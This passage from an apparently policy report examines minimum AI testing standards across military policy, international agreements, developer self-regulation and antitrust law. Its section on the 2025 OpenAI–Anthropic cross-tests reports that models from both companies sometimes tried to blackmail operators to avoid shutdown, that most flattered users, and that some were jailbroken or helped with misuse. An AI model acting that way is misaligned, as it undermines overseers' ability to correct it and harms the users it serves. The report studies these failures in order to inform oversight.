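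A system must pass this review before release, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". Officials who believe they are in a race will find it easy to see an urgent need, so the waiver will be easiest to justify when the pressure to skip tests is greatest.

A separate office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the testing of major weapons, whether or not they use AI. Congress created it in 1983, and the Senate confirms its head, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Operational tests show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications, as the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight points out in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. By law, a major weapon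 program can't go beyond limited production until it has completed these tests. This is a minimum testing standard, although the law leaves the amount of testing to each program's test plan.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said the office did redundant work that wasn't required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former defense officials said the cuts might speed up fielding but could also remove independent oversight.

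GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office had 173 weapon programs on its oversight list in 2025, so the new staffing level leaves about one person for every four programs, down from one for every two. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programs, sometimes in fields they didn't know. They feared that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, and that the armed services could avoid some tests by moving programs into a faster procurement track, which the Pentagon uses more and more.

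Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026, from what the government now calls the Department of War (2026), also favored speed. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they hold back rapid experimentation and fielding, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks".

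The strategy requires AI suppliers to make their latest models available to the military within 30 days of public release. The 20 business days of testing in the EU's code of practice would take up nearly all of that time, unless military testers got the model before the public did. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. It can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons, but it can waive the requirements of Directive 3000.09, which is a department policy.

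Hegseth wants troops to try AI systems in continuous field experiments and report problems within days, which may reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. That approach is much better suited to office software, where the first fault might waste someone's afternoon, than to an armed drone patrolling near another country's ships.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. Five days after the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review into law and set criteria for testing. The bill would also require the Pentagon to record system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and would make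 the test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon had just proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

Foreign governments can read these documents too. Scharre had advised states to show that they value safe systems by spending money on testing, which is more convincing than a speech. He also advised them not to talk of an "AI arms race", a phrase that Hegseth's memo uses. A Chinese planner now has good reason to expect the United States to test less. Many Americans already expect the same of China. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a US government panel, predicted that Russia and China would probably field AI systems after less rigorous testing than comparable American ones. If each side expects the other to rush, a race can start even if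 neither wants one.

### What governments have promised each other

Horowitz and Scharre proposed several confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce mistrust and accidents. Leaders could publicly stress the importance of testing, ideally while investing in it. States could publish how they test military AI, agree on international testing standards, and share civilian research on AI safety. None of these would require a treaty or foreign inspectors.

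The US State Department adopted part of this agenda in February 2023 with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to Lawfare's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), the declaration urged states to check that AI systems comply with international law, keep them auditable, preserve human judgment, and test them for safety and alignment. A later version calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing" throughout a system's life. It also calls on states to monitor whether critical safety features still work in systems that continue to learn. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not.

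Lawfare defended the broad wording because many countries could easily accept it. Such wording is a reasonable way to start a norm, but it doesn't set a minimum, because each state decides for itself what testing is appropriate.

Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts, but support from the main rivals has shrunk. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that included robust testing among its principles, and the United States and China did not sign. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want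 to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

According to *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, 2024), experts at the Seoul summit also thought that testers must find ways to explain results to the people who use AI systems or decide whether to use them. A commander who doesn't know that testers tried a drone only in clear weather may send it into fog. A testing standard for armies therefore has to cover what commanders learn from the tests as well as the tests themselves.

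The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and another on military AI a year later. Both affirm that international law applies and ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, but neither is binding or sets a minimum for testing. The UN had hoped for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but governments haven't agreed on one, partly because they disagree about what counts as such a weapon, according to Just Security. A testing standard could avoid some of this dispute by covering any weapon that relies heavily on AI, no matter how much control its operator keeps.

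### The 2024 model practices

The most detailed international text on testing military AI came from experts who couldn't commit any government to it. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed the 22 model practices in December 2024 after nearly two years of unofficial talks, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). Earlier meetings had brought together academics and former officials, some with military or intelligence backgrounds. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation) gives a longer version of the practices.

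Ten practices deal with design and development. Developers should plan for testing from the start and test under conditions as close as possible to real use. Armies often have little data on enemy equipment, so they may have to add artificial data, and they should record where all their data came from. They should also decide in advance how far to rely on simulations and how to check that the simulations are realistic. This matters most for systems that an enemy will try to jam or deceive.

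Under the same group of practices, testers should also find out whether operators can supervise a system in combat conditions, so that human commanders remain responsible for choosing targets. If a weapon or decision-support system uses generative AI, the army must specify how much error it will accept and test whether the system stays within that limit. Under the practices, the limit should be "negligible", but each army chooses the number.

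Once a system is ready for use, armies should test all of it, including its connections to older equipment, because parts that work separately may fail together. Red teams should challenge the assumptions behind its design before anyone deploys it. Planners should identify the catastrophic errors it could make, especially in strategic command systems, and work out how to prevent or detect them.

Armies should also retest a system each time they send it to a different environment, and keep testing it until they retire it. A drone that works over the desert would need new tests before it was used at sea. Systems that learn while in service need special care because they may change in ways nobody has tested. The text allows lighter tests for routine updates than for a first deployment. This is sensible, but an army in a hurry could describe a major change as routine.

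The last seven practices concern relations between states. Governments should discuss testing standards, learn from each other's experience and consider training programs. They should also consider common rules for investigating serious accidents, including which accidents require an investigation, whether foreigners may take part, how to protect secrets and how much to publish. Until they have more experience with military AI, governments should follow the precautionary principle by pausing to review any new system whose effects are unknown or disputed.

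The experts recommended that states consider which practices could become binding and how to enforce them, but did not settle either question themselves. None of the practices sets a number of tests, a testing period or a pass mark, so the text is incomplete as a minimum testing standard. It is still useful because experts from rival countries agreed on what good testing involves, including fairly specific steps such as retesting before a move to a new environment. Governments that wanted a minimum standard could start with the steps that are easiest to describe precisely.

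### Why testing may be easier to accept than limits

Armies rarely give up weapons they find useful. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) compares chemical and nuclear weapons. Nearly all states have renounced chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible, but the states that have them won't give them up because they are much more valuable. An agreement to limit an effective AI weapon would face the same resistance. A testing standard lets an army keep its weapon and makes it more reliable, so the army gives up only time and money.

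The United States and China also each gain from the other's tests, since a Chinese drone that mistakes an American ship for a target, or the reverse, could start a fight that neither government wanted.

The main drawback of helping a rival test its AI, according to Horowitz and Scharre, is that the rival's weapons will also work better in a war. Governments therefore have to weigh the danger that an enemy's system will malfunction against the danger that it will work well, and the answer depends on the system. If an enemy missile's guidance fails in battle, the missile may miss, which helps the side under attack. But if an enemy's early-warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, the enemy may strike a country that did nothing. Rivals have the most to gain from sharing ways to test warning systems and armed vehicles that operate near each other in peacetime, and little reason to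 share ways to test a missile's accuracy.

Lamberth and Scharre list other conditions that help arms control succeed, and a testing standard meets some of them. States find it hard to keep rules they might break by accident. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, but that restraint collapsed after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. A government is less likely to skip a test by mistake, because it controls its own testing schedule.

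Agreements also work better when few countries have to join and when they apply in peacetime. The American and Soviet treaties on nuclear arms had complicated rules, but they needed only two parties and limited what each side built in peacetime. Many armies will use AI, but an agreement between the United States and China could influence the rest, and a testing standard could work in a similar way before a war. During a war, a month's delay for testing could lead to more deaths, and armies would be much more tempted to skip the tests.

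A testing standard does worse on clarity. Complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, partly because everyone can tell when someone has broken them. A requirement to "test rigorously" lacks that clarity, but very precise wording can leave loopholes. Before the First World War, states had banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without breaking the letter of the rule. A treaty that named particular tests might likewise miss the dangers of a new kind of system.

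The main agreement between the United States and China on military AI limits its use rather than setting a testing standard. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule is simple, and neither side gave up anything it wanted, since no leader is eager to hand that decision to a machine. Testing standards may be easier to accept than limits on useful weapons, but limits on things nobody wants to do are easier to accept than either.

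### Why testing is harder to verify

States keep most arms agreements because they fear others will respond to a violation in kind. The political scientist James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 conflicts between 1900 and 1991 and found that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. Such deterrence works only if each side can see what the other does. A country can count another's missile silos from space, but it can't see how many tests the other's army ran on its AI.

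Inspectors could ask to see test records, but armies have strong reasons to refuse, because a weapon's failed tests reveal ways to defeat it. If a drone loses its target in heavy smoke, for example, an enemy who learns this can use smoke against it. Arms inspections often involve some trade-off between openness and security, but test results are especially revealing because testers look for weaknesses.

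Another problem, Lamberth and Scharre point out, is that a state could update a system's software after inspectors have examined it, which is far quicker than building another missile. Frequent updates make testing difficult even for an honest army. If a full test takes three months and the army updates the software every month, it will replace each version before the test of that version is finished. It can test only the changes instead, but a small change may affect parts of the system that nobody thought to check again.

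Lamberth and Scharre discuss four ways to verify agreements on military AI, though none was meant specifically for testing standards:

- Inspectors could install devices that report any change to a weapon's software, or states could build the approved software permanently into the hardware. This would deal with secret updates, but the monitoring technology needs further development. An alert could also cause alarm if an army made an innocent improvement just before a crisis.
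- States could limit features that outsiders can see, such as a drone's size or payload. These features don't reveal how well anyone tested the drone.
- States could regulate how autonomous vehicles behave, for example when they come close to another country's ships. Rivals could watch for violations, though a software update could quickly change the behavior.
- States could control the advanced chips needed to train large models. This affects who can build a system but not whether they test it.

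Rules on behavior are the most promising of these for a testing standard, because outsiders can see whether a country follows them. An American captain can't check how a Chinese patrol drone did in its tests, but can see whether it keeps its distance. A drone that behaves predictably for years has probably had decent testing. A country bound by such a rule also has a reason to test, since a violation would be public. But such rules don't work for systems that outsiders can't observe, such as AI in nuclear command networks, where a failure could do the most harm.

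An agreement can be useful even when verification is weak. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons even though no written agreement required it. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that an agreement's legal status matters less than whether states expect others to respond in kind. In these cases, though, each side had some chance of noticing a violation. If one side broke an agreement to test its AI, its rival might not notice until after an accident.

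### What armies can share without revealing capabilities

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that armed forces publish how they test their AI but keep the results secret. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, which it encourages other countries to conduct even though it doesn't share its own reviews of specific weapons.

| What an army shares | What a rival learns | What stays secret |
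|---|---|---|
| Test procedures | Which kinds of failure the army looks for | How any particular weapon performed |
| Standards for how much testing each risk requires | How cautious the army intends to be | Which weapons barely passed |
| Rules for how autonomous vehicles behave | How to avoid provoking them | The software behind the behavior |
| Incident notices | That an event may have been an accident | The technical fault |
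| Full test results | How well the weapon works and how to defeat it | Very little |

The 2024 model practices similarly recommend that states consider publishing their design policies, their criteria for deciding how rigorously to test critical parts, their scale for judging how serious an accident could be, and their legal review procedures. Other governments could compare these criteria even if they never saw a test.

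The US Department of Defense has published some of this material in its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which sets out methods for testing autonomous systems during development. The guidebook recommends breaking a mission into parts, testing repeatedly and combining the evidence. It also warns that "black box" AI components may perform in unknown ways in untested situations. A foreign army could use this advice without learning anything about the weaknesses of a particular American weapon.

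Published procedures show what an army intends to do, but a rival will reasonably wonder whether the army follows them. A government that praises testing in public while cutting its test office may lose credibility and damage the norm of testing. Staff numbers, budgets and test ranges are harder to fake than a policy document, and other countries can often observe them. The cuts to the American test office therefore matter to other countries, whatever the guidebook recommends.

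Incident notices could help just after something has gone wrong, when the danger is greatest. If an autonomous boat rams a foreign patrol ship, its owner could use a hotline to say that the boat malfunctioned and explain how it is regaining control of the rest of the fleet. Horowitz and Scharre would include such a channel in an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Countries would also tell each other when they planned to use autonomous systems in disputed areas.

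A government could abuse these notices by calling a deliberate attack a malfunction. Rivals would be more likely to believe a notice if the sender had reported embarrassing accidents before, let outsiders help investigate, or stopped using the system until engineers repaired it. Records of how the weapon chose its targets would also help. The Senate committee's draft would require autonomous weapons to keep such records, although the Pentagon would probably hesitate to show them to China.

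In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's army, called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as a model. The two countries had already signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents continued. Autonomous vehicles may follow agreed rules on distance and signaling more consistently than human crews, but only if their owners program in those rules and test whether the vehicles follow them.

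## Can developers set a testing standard among themselves?

Developers could set a testing standard among themselves without waiting for governments to pass a law. They know more about testing frontier models than any legislature does, and they could agree within weeks on tests that each must finish before launching a model. But a company in a race may gain by breaking the agreement, and it risks little if there is no penalty.

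*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for competing laboratories to cooperate, from sharing test methods to pausing together. The table covers a similar range, from the weakest agreement to the strongest.

| Agreement | What a defector gains | How others would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel public pledges | Credit for the pledge without the work | Missing or thin safety reports |
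| Shared test methods | A better score from an easier version of the test | Outsiders repeat the test once the model is on sale |
| Testing each other's models | Knowledge of rivals' weaknesses while hiding its own | A refusal is obvious, but a hidden internal model is not |
| A joint minimum before release | A head start | The company launches before an agreed tester has confirmed the results |
| A promise to hold back if others do | A lead over the companies that paused | Launches are public, but training is not |

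### What a broken promise is worth

If a period's full profit is $1 billion in the earlier example with a 55 percent chance of an unsafe product, a firm that skips a test while its rival completes it gains $80 million. But the rival can respond by skipping all its later tests. Both firms then earn $175 million per model instead of $225 million, so the firm that cheated loses $50 million on each later model, and after two of them it has lost more than it gained.

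Leading developers launch several models a year, so an agreement without penalties could hold for a while, as long as they notice cheating quickly and nobody knows which launch will be the last. The agreement would be weakest when it mattered most, when a developer expects its next model to win the whole race and so has no later profits to protect. Retaliation also becomes clumsier as more developers join, because companies that drop their tests to punish one cheat also hurt the others that kept their word.

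Companies could instead each pay a deposit into a common fund and forfeit it if an auditor caught them skipping a test. If the auditor had a 50% chance of catching a skipped test, a deposit of more than $160 million would outweigh the $80 million gain from skipping it. The main agreements among frontier developers so far contain nothing like this.

### What happened to earlier pledges

Developers have mostly relied on parallel public pledges. Fifteen American companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored all 16 on what they publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI came first with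 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models against theft. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a low score broke its promises or kept them without disclosing it.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to define in advance which risks it considered intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. This is close to a release gate, but each company chose its own limit and judged its own models.

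The signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety policies. The deadline had some effect, as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week or so before the summit, though xAI had only a draft. METR counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025, so roughly two in five signatories had missed the deadline or produced nothing that METR counted.

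It proved harder to judge whether companies had kept their promises than whether they had published them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to users in March 2025 without a safety report, explaining that the release was experimental, and published a short report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Outsiders noticed the missing report at once, but the signatories had not agreed on when a model counts as released, and there was no penalty for a breach. A joint testing standard would first need to define release.

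### Shared methods and tests of rivals' models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Felstead's list of members does not include xAI. The Forum publishes guidance on how to run and report tests, and helps pay for independent research through its AI Safety Fund. In March 2025 it announced that members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Felstead found very few public details about how this works.

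Shared testing methods make cheating easier to detect. If two companies run the same hacking exercises with the same amount of computing power, a suspiciously good result stands out. But the Forum doesn't require its members to run any test or delay any model, so its guidance alone can't protect a careful company from a faster rival.

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and published their findings in August.

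OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Anthropic mainly tested for misaligned behavior in simulated situations. It judged o3 to be as well aligned as its own models or better, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing to help with misuse, including requests about drug synthesis and terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed a worrying tendency to flatter users or go along with their delusions. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their human operators to avoid being shut down.

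A company that tests a rival's model has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look hard for them. It could also exaggerate them, but there is little sign that either company did, since both published results favorable to the other's models. The exercise was less relevant to a race because all the models were already on sale, so neither company had to wait for the other's findings. Neither let the other test its next model.

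To make such an exercise a minimum standard, the companies would have to finish it before release, which would give a competitor a look at an unreleased product and some control over its launch date. An independent tester using methods from both companies would avoid much of this problem. A dispute between companies can also disrupt access. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow safety tests.

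### Promising to hold back if others do

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for developers to pause together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and any developer whose model failed would pause some of its work and notify the others. The others would then pause related work too, until everyone understood the danger and had suitable precautions in place. The reporting developer would therefore not fall behind, so it would have less reason to hide a bad result.

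Such a scheme offers a large reward for cheating, because a company that secretly keeps training gains on every rival that has stopped. Outsiders would have little chance of spotting a company that only pretended to pause. They learned of OpenAI's two-week training pause in the summer of 2026 because OpenAI announced it. To verify a pause, inspectors would need to see how a company was using its chips.

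Companies have made conditional promises on their own, such as Anthropic's promises to delay a model in certain situations. OpenAI goes further in its Charter, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. But OpenAI decides whether a rival fits that description, so rivals can't rely much on the promise.

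A conditional promise also fails if an important competitor won't join. In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said each company was responsible for making its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He cited liability and competition as reasons for staying out of the push to slow development, according to Constantin's *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (2026). Two weeks later, he was the main author of an agreement that all of Meta's closest American rivals signed.

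### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The government's later statements name SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though they attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

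The accord has four layers:

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes any problems |
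| External audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all these teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". When asked about misuse of AI, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would respond. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies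 for deceiving the public and would be the obvious agency to act against a company that promised an audit and skipped it.

The September text had no timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on deadlines at a December 3 meeting with the government's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review whether it is keeping to the accord. The deadlines are voluntary too, and the auditors have none for finishing their work.

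The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to "minimum internal standards". Each company can therefore write its own, as under California's law, so the standards don't guarantee a minimum level of testing. An auditor could truthfully report that a lax company's controls were working as intended. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly criticizes the accord for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

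The first layer could still become a minimum standard. It already names dangers that all six companies must monitor, and it covers training as well as deployment. At their regular meetings, the companies could agree on tests for each danger, how much effort to put into them, and what result a model must achieve. If they also agreed not to launch a model until the external auditor had checked its results, B would have to wait as long as A. The internal teams and board committees matter less to the race because they govern how each company manages itself. A common testing standard would still leave the companies free to race on research, as they do in Gan's model.

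### What developers can do that legislators can't

The accord shows how quickly companies can act. Zuckerberg got the idea from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before the signing, and circulated a draft before the lunch. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would give the government 180 days after passage just to write its first minimum requirements. Developers can also revise a test as soon as a model learns to cheat on it, and they know from their own failures where to look for problems.

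An agreement among companies may also be the only national standard available for now. Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI, according to Duball. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard, though one that leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI.

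But companies sign only what they find acceptable, so the least willing member of a voluntary agreement has the most influence over its terms. The accord fits this pattern, since Zuckerberg had said that safety was up to each company and the text he drafted lets each one choose its own level. A standard that every member already meets could still stop testing from getting worse, but it wouldn't make anyone test more.

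Companies outside the agreement can also undercut its members. Microsoft and Amazon can test as they like, and so can the Chinese developers whose open-weight models compete with American ones. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks.

### Two industries that tried to police themselves

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. They had realised that another bad accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry, and every operator joined. INPO sends teams of experts, including engineers from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and discusses the grades privately with the operators' chief executives, so a badly run company is embarrassed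 in front of its peers. The industry's insurer also takes the grades into account.

Significant safety events fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997. The median plant produced about 63 percent of its possible output in 1980 and almost 90 percent in 2000, which suggests that safer plants were also more profitable. INPO can't take all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules over the same period.

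INPO also needed the regulator's help. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and concludes that INPO's peer pressure worked partly because the NRC backed it.

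The chemical industry's program, Responsible Care, began with weaker enforcement. The American trade association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, but in the early years they faced no compulsory outside audits and no serious penalty for ignoring the codes.

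A 2000 study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the program. A company could apparently use its membership to look responsible while doing less. The industry association later required members to get outside certification.

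By contrast, the same two economists found that the program reduced accidents by about 69 percent. A likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. If so, an agreement among AI developers would work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as a model that deletes customers' files. It would do less to prevent harm to strangers when nobody can trace that harm to a particular model.

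### How far AI developers resemble nuclear operators

Frontier developers have some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are only a few developers, and an accident at one can damage them all. The attack on Hugging Face led to lawsuits against OpenAI, but it also strengthened calls for rules that would bind every developer.

Unlike AI developers, most American power companies in INPO's early years were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers. A utility that shared its safety methods or closed a reactor for repairs lost no business to the utility in the next state. AI developers that took similar steps would lose customers within weeks, so they need stronger penalties than nuclear operators did, and so far they have none.

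Suppliers and insurers could provide some enforcement. Nvidia has signed the accord and sells chips to most of its rivals that also signed, so it could in principle refuse to supply a developer that skipped the agreed tests. But it would lose sales, and the refusal might be illegal. Insurers could charge more for untested models, and they would have a better motive than Nvidia because they would pay for some of the damage.

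There is also no regulator with the power to shut down a careless company. Until there is one, the threat of a law may be the best substitute. The January 31 deadline falls a few weeks after Democrats take control of Congress, and companies that fear strict legislation have a reason to show that the accord works. If they agree on common tests, Congress could write those tests into law and apply them to Microsoft, Amazon and anyone else who didn't sign.

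## Would an agreement among developers break antitrust law?

Antitrust law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a shared testing standard limits one way that developers compete. In the United States, developers can probably share test methods and adopt a common test with little legal risk. The legality of a joint minimum testing period is less certain. An agreement to delay releases, or to punish companies that refuse to join, could be illegal even if all the developers involved want to prevent a catastrophe.

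### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade somehow, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains the two main ways courts decide what is unreasonable. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal per se, and the companies can't defend them by pointing to good results. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, under which they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

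A rule-of-reason case has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing output or quality. The companies can then show that the agreement also helps competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. OpenAI made the decision to delay Astra in August 2026 alone, so it did not risk violating Section 1. If it had promised Anthropic the delay in exchange for a delay by Anthropic, that would have been an agreement, even with nothing in writing.

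Customers who win an antitrust case collect three times what they lost. Suppose an agreement delayed a better model by a month, and a court put the loss at $2 for each of 30 million subscribers. The total loss would be $60 million, and the plaintiffs could collect the full $180 million award from any one of the companies. A developer that breaks its own published testing plan in California faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation. A cautious lawyer may therefore worry more about a testing agreement with rivals than about a broken testing plan.

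### Why the race itself is a poor defense

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do hasty work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the danger was real. The Court said that Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so a defense could not rest "on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", and the engineers should take that argument to Congress.

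Bores makes the same argument in his story about Companies A and B. If the companies told a judge they had agreed to test for six months because competition would otherwise shorten their tests, they would be repeating what the engineers said.

Developers would do better to argue that the agreement improves competition. Customers can't easily see how well a developer has tested a model, so a common test might help them compare products and reward the safer one. The Supreme Court was open to a similar argument in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). It held that courts should look more closely at limits on dentists' advertising before condemning them, partly because patients have trouble judging dental work and misleading advertisements could distort their choices.

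But this defense covers only some of a testing standard's purposes. Testing how often a model makes mistakes helps buyers such as hospitals, but testing whether it could help someone build a weapon mostly protects people who never bought it. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert argued that weighing such benefits against lost competition is outside the agencies' authority, and that the engineers' case arguably rules it out.

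### From shared methods to a boycott

The legal risk rises as companies give up more of their freedom to decide what to sell and when, and it rises further if they pressure outsiders.

| Agreement | How a court would probably judge it | Risk | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Rule of reason | Low | Talk of prices, launch dates or unreleased products |
| A common test | Rule of reason | Low | A test that favors the companies that wrote it |
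| A joint minimum testing period | Probably rule of reason | Uncertain | A period longer than the tests need |
| An agreement to delay release | Rule of reason, or illegal per se | High | No specific danger and no end date |
| A boycott of firms that refuse | Illegal per se if the group controls something rivals need | Highest | Unfair tests, or no right of appeal |

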